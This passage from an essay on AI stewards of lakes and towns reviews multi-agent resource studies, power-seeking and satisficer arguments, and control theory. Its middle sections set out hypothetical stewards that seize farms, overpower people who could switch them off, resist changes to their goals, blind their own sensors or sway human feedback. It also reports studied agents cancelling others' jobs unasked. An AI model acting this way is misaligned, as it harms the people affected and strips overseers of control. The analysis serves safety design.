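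When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups that couldn't. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. When the lake's yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four of the five agents, law-making groups succeeded in one of 40 runs. In viability theory's terms, no policy could feed all five from that lake alone.

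The agents seem to have understood the problem, since they often proposed laws that would remove a member, but they voted nearly all of these down. In a separate test, the same removal law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no one. Starting with a store of 100 units raised the success rate to 11 runs in 40, mostly without any removals. Reserves may therefore be a better answer to scarcity than hard choices such as removing a member.

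### One agent for everyone, or one each

In all of these games, each agent looks after its own interests. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, asked whether a group does better with one agent that serves everybody. They compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had their own agent, across five recent models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when the team could communicate:

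| Task | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Value of work done, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth task, ordering food or booking trips for a group, the coordinator honoured one person's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

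The causes of failure differed by task. In the computing budget task, a smaller share of agents acted as teams grew. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without asking. In the group order task, an agent often checked out before a colleague's message reached it. When checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again.

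In the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents tended to offer urgent patients a later appointment instead of moving a routine one, even when the team had all the facts. Telling them to book urgent patients the same day, act on what they heard and finish the booking before ending the call raised their success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%. The coordinator managed 84% without those instructions. The agents seem to have misjudged what users wanted most, and the gap between one agent and many can change with the instructions. Adding a lead agent also improved the budget teams' results at every team size, which matters for any plan to have many local stewards.

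Too much restraint or too much agreement can also waste a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of sixteen agents one job to complete on either of two servers. Server A broke down and then recovered, but its delayed status report still showed it as down. Agents that had been using server B never tried A when they were given only the basic instructions or a reminder of them.

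In another test, nine jobs were left for the final round. A could complete six of them and B could complete two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had been told how A might recover and saw proof that A was working, all nine agents chose A in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs and left B idle. Sending seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight.

Each agent had read the evidence correctly, but all of them had the same information and responded in the same way, so they failed to coordinate. Giving the agents different numbers, with no instruction on how to use them, made GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and complete more jobs. All five models in the study, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, left some capacity unused, so coordination failures are not just a weakness of old models.

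### Agents trained to manage a simulated world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward instead of an instruction, so the agent has no instruction to misread. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) applied this method to two simplified models of the climate, the economy and society. In these models, the agent found previously unknown policies that led to a sustainable future. It learned, for example, that the timing of carbon taxes and renewable energy subsidies was crucial.

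This is a practical complement to viability theory, because the agent can look for a safe route without mapping every safe state. If it finds one, a safe route exists in the model, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because the training may have been too short. The agent also learns by causing collapses, which do no harm in a simulation, so its policy is only as good as the model.

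A trained agent doesn't always beat a simple rule. In the textbook fishery, the agent that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained did only about as well as the rule of catching whatever exceeds a target stock. Training helps more when the state of the fishery is harder to summarise, as in the 2024 simulations where the program used the average weight of the fish as well as their total weight. A fair comparison would give the simple rule both measurements too, because the program's advantage may otherwise come from better information rather than from learning.

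Developers could also train language models to care more about living systems. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a small amount of training on designs inspired by nature can make models favour biological solutions to problems such as energy supply. The paper expresses doubt that this would make them better stewards of the planet. That doubt seems reasonable, since an engineer who copies a leaf to make a solar panel could still neglect the forest.

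### Simulated cities

Tests in simulated cities have not yet been designed to see whether an AI keeps a balance when told to. *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1* (2020) trained an agent on Micropolis, the open-source version of SimCity. The agent could see traffic, electricity supply and the demand for homes, shops and industry, but it was rewarded for population growth. The designers let 100 ticks of game time pass between its actions so that people had time to move into new homes before the agent built over them.

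Language models have since taken on more roles. In *SimCity* (2025), a separate project named after the game, they act as households, firms, a central bank and a government, mainly to study the economy of a growing city. *Emergence World* (2026) set up five identical towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of those four models. Each condition had only one town, so differences between towns could be due to chance, and the study says it isn't meant to rank the models.

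A lack of basic competence may be an obstacle too. *AI agents play SimCity through a REST API* describes a service that lets anyone's AI agent play mayor in Micropolis. Its developer calls language models "awful at the spatial stuff" and says they scatter buildings at random and struggle with roads and power lines. This is one person's impression, with no scores or named models, but it points to a difficulty in designing such tests. If a simulated Eighth Street declined under an AI mayor, the cause might be a badly placed road rather than how the mayor balanced rents against variety.

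## Whether staying within limits is maximisation under another name

In simulated fisheries and towns, AI agents mostly failed by missing their targets. A critic can argue that an agent that reliably hit its targets could still be dangerous, because keeping a lake within limits is just maximising an unusual score.

### How limits become a score

The objection rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, each of which gives known probabilities of various outcomes. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

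- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The agent chooses as though it calculated expected utilities, even if it never does.

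The goal "keep the lake within its limits for fifty years" is easy to write as a maximisation problem. A future in which the lake meets every limit scores 1, and any other future scores 0. The expected score is then the probability of success, so an agent maximising it picks whatever makes success most likely. The agent never finishes, because a probability below 1 can always go a little higher.

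### From 99% to 99.9%

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep testing them to become more certain that they meet the specification. Each test is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, unless it has something better to do. Bostrom adds that an agent that cares about only one small region, as a lake steward might, would still have reason to gather resources from far outside it and build ever stronger defences.

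Suppose ordinary management gives the lake a 99% chance of staying within its limits. Most of the remaining risk comes from people. Farmers spill slurry, visitors' boats bring in foreign mussels, and officials might switch the steward off.

| Extra measure | Chance of success | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | |
| Take over the farms and run them | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| Fence off the lake and keep everyone out | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
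| Overpower anyone who could switch the steward off | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

Few people would evict the farmers for the sake of 0.9 percentage points. But the agent's score depends only on the limits, so the eviction counts as pure gain. A limit on farm income wouldn't protect the farmers, because the farms could still make a profit with the steward in charge. The gains beyond 99% can total at most one percentage point, yet the agent would pursue every one of them.

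The argument assumes that the extra measures don't lower the agent's score, and Bostrom says so. If each measure took 0.001 off the score, the agent would still take over the farms but wouldn't build the fence. Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become easier as technology improves, so a very advanced agent might find even tiny gains worthwhile.

Seizing the farms could also start a conflict that ruined the lake. If the chance of that were 2%, the chance of success would drop to about 98%. The agent would then do better to leave the farmers alone, but this risk protects people only while they are able to resist.

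Philosophers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but also proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a steward might have to choose between control of a dam and a bigger budget, and knowing that it wants power may not be enough to predict its choice. Tarsney argues that predictions are firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A steward that can only open and close the gates of one dam is therefore much less of a worry than one that could plausibly take over a region.

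### Stopping at a fixed probability

An obvious reply is to tell the steward that 99% is enough. An agent that follows this rule doesn't maximise the score of 1 or 0, and its preferences violate the independence condition. It finds a 99% plan and a 99.9% plan equally good. But if it tosses a coin to choose between the 99% plan and a 98.5% plan, the overall chance is 98.75%, which is too low. If it does the same with the 99.9% plan and the 98.5% plan, the overall chance is 99.2%, which is good enough.

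*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) points out a weakness in this reply. An agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents can reach its target either by working out a good plan or by creating a maximiser to do the planning. The maximiser will do at least as well, so the agent may well create one if that is easier than working out a plan. The maximiser then meets the original steward's target and goes on to fence off the lake.

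The title overstates the argument, which shows only that a satisficer's goal doesn't rule this plan out. The satisficer has no reason to prefer it to any other plan that reaches the target. A commenter, BruceyB, added a case in which the agent does have a reason. Sally, who wants an average of at least 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her average would be 8.5, which is too low. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, her average is 9.

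But 9 is also the highest average anyone could get in this game, so the target left Sally no slack. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. A steward therefore has less reason to become a maximiser if it can comfortably meet its limits.

Designers might also require that the steward's estimate of success never fall below 99%. But according to a reply in the discussion of Armstrong's post, an agent that has reached its target can then blind itself or switch itself off, because without new information it never has to lower its estimate. A lake steward could do this by disconnecting its sensors.

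In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considers an agent that must keep its expected score between a lower and an upper bound. The agent has no direct reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed the upper bound. It can stay within the bounds by taking the better of two options when both are above a certain level, and choosing at random otherwise. If that level is 0.5, the agent takes 0.9 over 0.6 but tosses a coin between 0.9 and 0.1, and also between 0.6 and 0.1. No utility function over the options fits these choices, because it would have to rate 0.9 and 0.6 as both equal to 0.1, and therefore equal to each other.

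Armstrong doesn't claim that this design is useful, and it would be a strange way to manage a lake. If the upper bound were 99.5% and the lake were 99.9% safe, the steward would have to make it less safe. An upper bound makes more sense for what the steward controls, such as money and land.

### Limiting effort and side effects

Designers could stop the steward's search for certainty by penalising it for the resources it uses, but the penalty has to cover the right ones. If it covers only the steward's own electricity, the steward can run a copy of itself, without the penalty, on someone else's computers. If it covers all the electricity used in the region, the steward has a reason to stop other people from using any.

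Designers could also treat the actions of the steward's copies and helpers as the steward's own, much as the law can hold an employer responsible for what employees do. The designers would then need a way to tell which events the steward had caused, which is hard in a system where most things affect one another.

Deadlines can help too. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on a later book by Bostrom, suggests that long-term investment in infrastructure is less valuable to an agent with a short time horizon and goals that need few resources. An agent with ten minutes to fetch some milk gains nothing by building a dairy business. But a lake needs a steward that looks decades ahead, because phosphorus builds up slowly. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that pursuing an end over a long period makes some means necessary, so people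 should expect to manage goals such as acquiring resources, not eliminate them.

One way to avoid this is to appoint the steward for a year at a time and include the slow variables in its limits. If the steward has to hand over a lake that is still inside its viability kernel, with soil phosphorus counted as part of the state, it must protect the distant future without planning for it. This works only if somebody knows roughly where the edge of the kernel is.

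A limit on side effects can bring back the original problem. An agent that scores 1 only if it has disturbed nothing can keep checking for disturbances, so this limit also needs some tolerance.

Adding more limits also helps, as it does for a homeostatic agent. A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that the things people value are so closely connected that an agent required to satisfy enough of them would find it hard to neglect the rest. That is plausible for water plants and fish, which often suffer together, but less so for people's power to dismiss the steward, because a lake can be in good condition without it.

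### Judging actions instead of outcomes

A rule can apply to the steward's actions, whatever their results. If a rule forbids evicting anyone, the steward may not do so, however much safer an eviction would make the lake. Marklund and colleagues call objectives of this kind deontological. Another example is training an AI to imitate what people do.

The drawback is that people have to know which actions are good. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, and that much of the promise of very capable AI depends on judging it by results. Giving that up would probably hurt a lake steward less than a medical researcher, since people already know that cutting phosphorus helps. It would hurt the steward more if an unfamiliar species invaded and nobody knew what to do.

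The rule also has to govern each action as the steward takes it. If the steward instead treats never evicting anyone as an outcome to make as likely as possible, it might lock out its operators in case they order an eviction.

### Whether the information bound applies to limits

Marklund and colleagues' lower bound on the information in a safe objective applies to any score for outcomes. It therefore covers an agent that maximises a score of 1 for staying within limits and 0 for everything else.

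However, many policies might earn the same top score, and the proof depends on how the agent chooses between them. Marklund and colleagues assume what they call consequentialist tie-breaking, in which the agent in effect has a fixed list of possible results and picks the first one that it can bring about with a top-scoring policy. An agent could instead rank the policies themselves, with the most ordinary at the top.

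The difference is very large in their toy case, where 1 in 1,000 outcomes is safe but up to 95% of policies could be. The table shows how often each agent would be safe, first with an objective that scores every outcome the same and then with limits that rule out half of the unsafe outcomes but no safe ones.

| How the agent breaks ties | All outcomes score the same | Half of unsafe outcomes ruled out |
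|---|---|---|
| First result on its list | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| First policy on its list | 95% | 97.4% |

An objective that scores every outcome the same contains no information. By the theorem's formula, an objective needs about 900 bits of information for an agent to be safe 95% of the time, yet the agent that chooses among policies is that safe with this uniform objective. The bound therefore doesn't cover a steward that prefers ordinary policies when several are good enough.

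This works only if the policies tie exactly. Ties are common in the toy case because each policy leads to one certain result. With a real lake, one policy will nearly always have a slightly better chance of staying within limits than the rest, and a maximiser will choose it without needing to break a tie. The steward needs a threshold, such as 99%, so that many policies count as equally good.

A threshold and a preference for ordinary policies therefore work well together. They also partly answer Armstrong, because building a maximiser is not an ordinary way to look after a lake. But like a quantilizer, they offer little protection where ordinary practice already does harm, and they make it harder for the steward to find new approaches.

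### Refusing to rank every outcome

Stewardship also may not meet the theorem's completeness condition. A town might have no settled view on whether a very clear lake with eight farms is better than a slightly cloudy one with ten. This doesn't mean the two are equally good, because if they were, making the clear lake a centimetre clearer would make it the better option, and it probably wouldn't.

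Some critics of current AI alignment work go further and argue that commitments, tastes and responsibilities differ in kind, and that treating them all as "values" on one scale erases the people whose way of life scores badly. They would rather give AI systems responsibilities with publicly known limits than a goal to optimise.

Designers can build an agent that works without a complete ranking. Dima and colleagues' aspiration-based agent, which keeps its measures separate, is one example.

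Incomplete preferences weaken the argument for certainty. If a steward can't compare being 99.9% safe with the farmers evicted to being 99% safe with the farmers still there, it has no reason to evict them. It also has no reason not to, so designers need to add a default, such as leaving things alone unless a change is clearly better.

Without a default, a series of reasonable choices could leave the town worse off. The steward might swap the very clear lake for the cloudy one, since neither is better, and later swap the cloudy lake for one with eight farms that is slightly less clear than the first. The town would then have lost a little clarity and gained nothing. The steward could avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, but it would have to remember its past choices. Tarsney notes that an expected-utility maximiser chooses without regard to them.

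### A steward that freezes the system

Leaving things alone is a sensible default when the steward is in doubt, but a steward that always did so would freeze the system. A steward that sought certainty of staying within limits would also freeze it, because change is a source of risk. Suppose each change of tenant on Eighth Street has a 0.1% chance of starting a decline that breaks a limit. With 20 changes a year, the risk over five years is about 10%. A steward could remove that risk by letting no tenant leave and no new one in. If such a steward had been in charge when the street was still nondescript, it would have stopped Abrams from bringing it to life.

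A steward might also defend limits that people no longer want. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in future, which gives it a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. If German foresters had built a steward in the 1850s, they might well have told it to keep a minimum area of spruce. A century later, the steward would have had a reason to resist the return to mixed forest.

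A steward can try to preserve either a system's current parts or its capacity to change. The current parts are easy to specify. A surveyor can list every shop on a street in a day, and the steward can then preserve the shops on that list. But then nothing new can replace a shop that no longer suits the street.

The capacity to change is much harder to write down. One approach is to count the futures that remain possible. If a street has ten shopfronts, and each can be a bookshop, a gallery, a workshop, a grocer or a restaurant, there are about 9.8 million possible arrangements. A rule that allows only restaurants leaves one. But if restaurants are divided into ten cuisines and each cuisine counts as a separate use, there are about 289 billion arrangements, and the same rule leaves 10 billion, or one in 29. The rule now looks far less restrictive, although its effect on the street is the same.

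A count of futures can also include ones that nobody can reach. For example, bookshops may be legal on every street in a city where no bookseller can afford the rent. A count also gives value to a lake's capacity to turn murky, as relative reachability does. The rule "preserve the capacity to change" therefore needs a list of which changes matter and to whom, and that list can be incomplete, like any other measure.

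A careful measure of people's power, such as Heitzig and Potham's, requires many decisions. The set of possible goals has to be wide enough to cover every course that events might take. The model of human behaviour has to allow for unstable goals, habits, social norms and what people expect of one another. The agent also has to value people's power both now and later, with a limit on how much of one it may trade for the other. Each decision is reasonable, but other decisions would produce an agent that protects different freedoms.

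Designers can avoid some of the freezing in simpler ways. They can set limits on what the parts do, such as how heavily water fleas graze the algae, and leave the species free to change. They can also let the limits expire, so that people have to renew or replace them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI should keep learning what people want while it works, from their feedback and by asking them. That would help with outdated limits, as long as the steward doesn't try to influence the answers. A steward that maximised its chance of success would have a reason to influence them, because lax limits are easier to meet.

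### What the theorem leaves open

Any fixed policy can be described as maximising a score that gives 1 to every complete history in which the steward follows the policy and 0 to every other history. Even a stone that lies still maximises a score defined in this way. Describing a steward as a maximiser in this sense can't show that it is dangerous, because the description fits safe stewards equally well.

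A critic who predicts that a steward will seize farms has to assume that the steward's score depends only on the condition of the lake. That isn't true of a steward that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success and then chooses the most ordinary of them, or of one with rules about its own actions.

The critic might answer that training will turn any capable agent into an expected-utility maximiser, because agents that break the theorem's conditions can suffer sure losses. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument. On a related point, Bostrom notes that a bookmaker could offer agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but these agents have little to fear if they expect to meet no such bookmaker or refuse to bet. A lake steward would rarely face anyone who could exploit it this way, although one that negotiated permits with property developers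 might.

Two stewards with different designs could behave identically for years. One maximises the chance of staying within the limits but has never had an opportunity to take over the farms. The other chooses ordinary plans that are good enough. Their behaviour would diverge once the farms' control systems went online and either steward could seize them. A good record before then is consistent with both designs, so the people in charge would need to know how their steward chooses between acceptable plans. They would also need to test it in a simulation where it could seize the farms before giving it that opportunity in reality.

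## What a steward must be able to see, predict and change

Even a steward with sensible limits and a safe way of choosing plans can fail to keep the lake healthy, because it may notice trouble too late or have no means of dealing with it. It needs enough different responses, a good enough model of the lake, and warning in time to act. It also has to learn without doing lasting damage, and to allow for people changing their behaviour in response to it. There must also be some way of staying within the limits, which is a question for viability theory. More capable AI could meet some of these conditions more easily, but others depend on the lake or on the people around it.

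### Enough responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby, who built the homeostat, worked out how many responses a controller needs. He used a table in which each row is a disturbance, such as a storm or a fish disease, and each column is a response, such as opening a sluice. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. The controller sees the disturbance and then picks a response. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes.

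Suppose the lake faces 60 possible disturbances and the steward has 12 responses. If the steward divides the disturbances evenly, each response handles five, and those five lead to five different outcomes. Any other split gives some response more than five, so the steward can't get below five different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes, which Ashby called the law of requisite variety. The steward may not be able to reach this minimum, because the same five outcomes may not be available under every response in the table.

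The number of responses a steward needs depends on how many conditions people will accept. A steward that had to keep the lake in exactly one condition would need at least 60 responses, but 12 might be enough if any of five conditions would do. This is a practical reason to give a steward ranges instead of set points.

The lake can also do some of the work. If a clear lake absorbs small pulses of phosphorus by itself, several disturbances lead to the same outcome with no change of response. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and includes it in the formula:

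V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, and K is the contribution from buffering. In base 2, V(D) is about 5.9 for 60 disturbances and V(R) is about 3.6 for 12 responses. If each outcome can appear five times in a column, K is about 2.3 and the minimum V(E) is zero, which corresponds to a single outcome. A steward that lets the water plants die loses some of this buffering and needs more responses to get the same result.

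Extra responses help only if the steward can tell when to use them. If its sensors can only sort the 60 disturbances into 12 kinds, a steward with 60 responses can do no better than one with 12. Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman in fog, who has all his usual levers but can't see where the trains are.

No invention can get round Ashby's law, because it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table, but AI could greatly increase the number of responses a steward has. Ashby argued that even Hitler's control over Germany amounted to no more than one person's capacity. An AI that read thousands of sensors and set a separate fertiliser limit for every field would have a much larger capacity, provided that people installed the sensors and gave it the authority. Giving it that authority conflicts with the safety case for keeping a steward's powers narrow. Protecting the lake's own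 buffering eases the conflict, because the steward then needs fewer powers.

The law is hard to apply exactly, because whether a lake faces 60 disturbances or 6,000 depends on how finely someone divides up the storms. The law is more useful for comparing two stewards of the same lake than for working out how many controls one of them should have.

### How good a model has to be

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby appear to show that a steward needs a model. They consider a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to each. They define a good regulator as one that makes the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure variation by entropy. With two possible outcomes, entropy is 1 bit if both are equally likely, about 0.47 bits if one happens 90% of the time, and zero if the same one always happens.

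To prove this, suppose that when the lake is low, the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could make the outcomes less varied by always aiming for whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore never produces different outcomes from the same state. Several responses may lead to the same outcome, but the simplest of the best regulators uses only one for each state. Conant and Ashby call it a model because a fixed rule connects the system's states to the regulator's actions.

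A fixed rule of this kind is just a policy. The textbook fishery's rule of catching only the surplus would qualify as a model, although it contains nothing about how fish breed. Wentworth (2021) makes this criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* and adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Conant and Ashby themselves accept that a needlessly complicated regulator can do equally well without being a model.

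Their definition of "good" is also odd for a steward, because any steady outcome meets it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) discusses a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F. A steward that kept the lake murky every year would also count as a good regulator.

Later work repairs the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to regulators with imperfect knowledge. Wentworth asks when a regulator must contain a model. Suppose a steward studies the lake now, stores what it learns, and finds out later which decision it faces. If it stores as little as it can while still always deciding optimally, and the possible decisions are varied enough, then what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the lake's present state.

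Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator able to keep a system within an acceptable set of states. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently as new observations arrive. But these beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a regulator, and the only belief an observer needs to attribute to it is that the door is in an acceptable position. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a lake's steward must understand anything about lakes.

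A stronger result holds for versatile agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve many different goals, each with many steps, must have learned to predict its environment. Their proof also shows how to extract the predictions. To find out how likely an action is to have a certain effect, someone lets the agent choose between getting that effect at most k times in 100 tries and getting it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If it switches goals when k is about 10, it is acting as though the probability were about 10%. Ecologists could use this method to check what a steward had learned about a lake.

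The predictions are accurate to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps (n = 101), and its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible chance (δ = 0.1). If the true probability of the effect, P, is 10%, the error is at most 4.5 percentage points. If P is 0.1%, the error is at most 0.47 points, but that is nearly five times P itself. A very capable agent could therefore be badly wrong about a rare collapse.

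Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, but keeps that assumption. Neither theorem therefore covers a lake that can be permanently damaged, which is the kind for which a steward most needs a good model.

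A steward with one narrow task may manage with a simple rule, as in the textbook fishery. An accurate model is more valuable when the steward has to decide where to use limited resources. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen, 2026) studies a line of connected places that can each be healthy or degraded. The boundary between the two states moves in whichever direction local conditions favour. Slightly changing conditions in a few places chosen by the paper's method could prevent tipping, bring about recovery, or confine a collapse to part of the line. The method used the system's exact equations, which nobody has for a real lake.

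AI can probably build better models than people can, because it can combine more data and test more explanations, but some systems will still be hard to predict. Bertolami and Nyström (2026) note in *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model* that if human pressure grows too fast, the Earth system could become chaotic, which would rule out prediction and control. In a chaotic system, small errors grow rapidly. If they double every year, measuring the system a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten years to a useful forecast.

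### Warning before a tipping point

Many controllers act only once something has gone wrong. Ashby's example is a heated water bath whose thermostat can't detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so it reacts only when the water cools. Such a controller can't be perfect, because its information comes from the errors it is meant to remove. It works well when small errors come before large ones. But a lake near a tipping point may look much as usual until it turns murky, so ecologists have searched for subtler warning signs.

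The best-known sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Suppose a share, a, of any disturbance to the lake is still there a year later, and random shocks with variance s² arrive every year. Over time, the variance of the lake's condition settles at

s² / (1 − a²)

If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the lake loses resilience, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.33s² to 5.26s². The correlation between one year and the next also rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A steward could in theory watch for both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

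Both signs can mislead. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance even if the lake's resilience hasn't changed. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, report that when one system affects another, variance and correlation can rise in the second because the first is in trouble. A lake might therefore set off an alarm because of changes in the river that feeds it. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signs but have no tipping point.

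The record in real ecosystems is poor. Fang and colleagues report a test by Burthe and others on 126 long-term datasets from seas and fresh waters.

| Sign | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising correlation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so these percentages appear to be shares of all the cases with an alarm, a shift or both. If so, only about one variance alarm in seven was correct, and rising variance gave warning of about a fifth of the shifts.

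O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, suggest one reason. They studied plant and animal plankton in nine closely monitored lakes and found the pattern expected of a true tipping point in only four of the 18 communities. Most warning signs did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than the rest, and a machine-learning model did poorly. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, are more hopeful about lakes, but they too treat the signs as evidence that resilience is changing, not as a way to tell when a shift will come.

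Results are better under controlled conditions. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (2016), an alarm set at one standard deviation gave false positives more than half the time. At two standard deviations, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, and the alarm still caught up to 65% of collapses. Even then, most of its alarms would be false if collapses were rare. If 50 lakes in 1,000 were heading for collapse, the alarm would correctly flag about 33 and wrongly flag 95, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

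An alarm that is right a quarter of the time is still worth acting on if the precaution reliably prevents the collapse and the collapse would do more than four times as much harm as the precaution. A steward could reasonably respond to such an alarm by asking farmers to use less fertiliser for a year, but not by closing their farms.

Some shifts give no warning of this kind. A storm can uproot the plants in a lake that had lost no resilience. A system can also tip because conditions change too fast, even if it could have coped with the same change happening more slowly. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple climate model that starts and ends with the same conditions in every run. It tips when the parameter for the speed of change is 0.18 but not when it is 0.16.

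The signs can even move in the opposite direction. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe cases in which recovery gets faster and variance falls before a shift. This can happen if the marble's bowl gets narrower instead of flatter, because the marble then returns sooner after a small push, but it takes less of a push to knock it out.

Fang and colleagues expect AI to help detect some of the shifts caused by rapid change. Satellite images can also make up for short records, because neighbouring patches become more alike as recovery from disturbances slows. But most records come from stable periods, so an AI has few real collapses to learn from. No AI, however intelligent, could find a warning of an unpredictable storm in earlier data, so the only protection is to keep the lake well away from its threshold.

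### Corrections that arrive late

A steward that measures accurately and responds firmly can still make things worse if its information is old. Suppose a steward uses a sluice to control the level of a lake, which has been 8 centimetres too high for some years. Each year the steward reads a report on the level and raises or lowers the lake by the full reported error. The table shows how far the level is from its target, in centimetres, with reports of different ages. In the last row, the steward corrects only a quarter of the reported error.

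| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current report | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One year old | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Two years old | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −16 | −8 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Two years old, quarter correction | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |

A steward working from a year-old report corrects the lake's level in the first year. The next report still shows the lake 8 centimetres too high, so the steward lowers it again, and the level swings between too high and too low indefinitely. If the report is two years old, the swings grow. Correcting only a quarter of the reported error each year stops the swings, but it takes four years to do what a steward with a current report does in one.

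Overshooting can do permanent harm if a threshold is close. Fang and colleagues cite a model of linked climate systems in which temporarily exceeding a temperature target raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%.

A steward can avoid the swings without acting so cautiously if it keeps track of what it has already done. The second time it reads that the lake was 8 centimetres too high, it can subtract the 8 centimetres it has removed since then and leave the sluice alone. This works only if it knows how much each change to the sluice alters the level.

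A steward can also act in advance, as animals do when they detect signs that their temperature is about to change. A lake steward could watch fertiliser sales and weather forecasts instead of waiting for the water to change colour.

AI can remove delays in collecting and analysing data, and can often predict effects before anyone measures them. It can't speed up the lake's recovery, because phosphorus already in the soil will keep washing in.

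### Learning without ruining the system

If farmers use the same amount of fertiliser every year, nobody can learn how the lake would respond to less by observing it. Adaptive management, which Holling and others developed in the 1970s, deals with this by treating each policy as an experiment. Managers write down what they expect, vary the policy on purpose, measure the result and revise their models.

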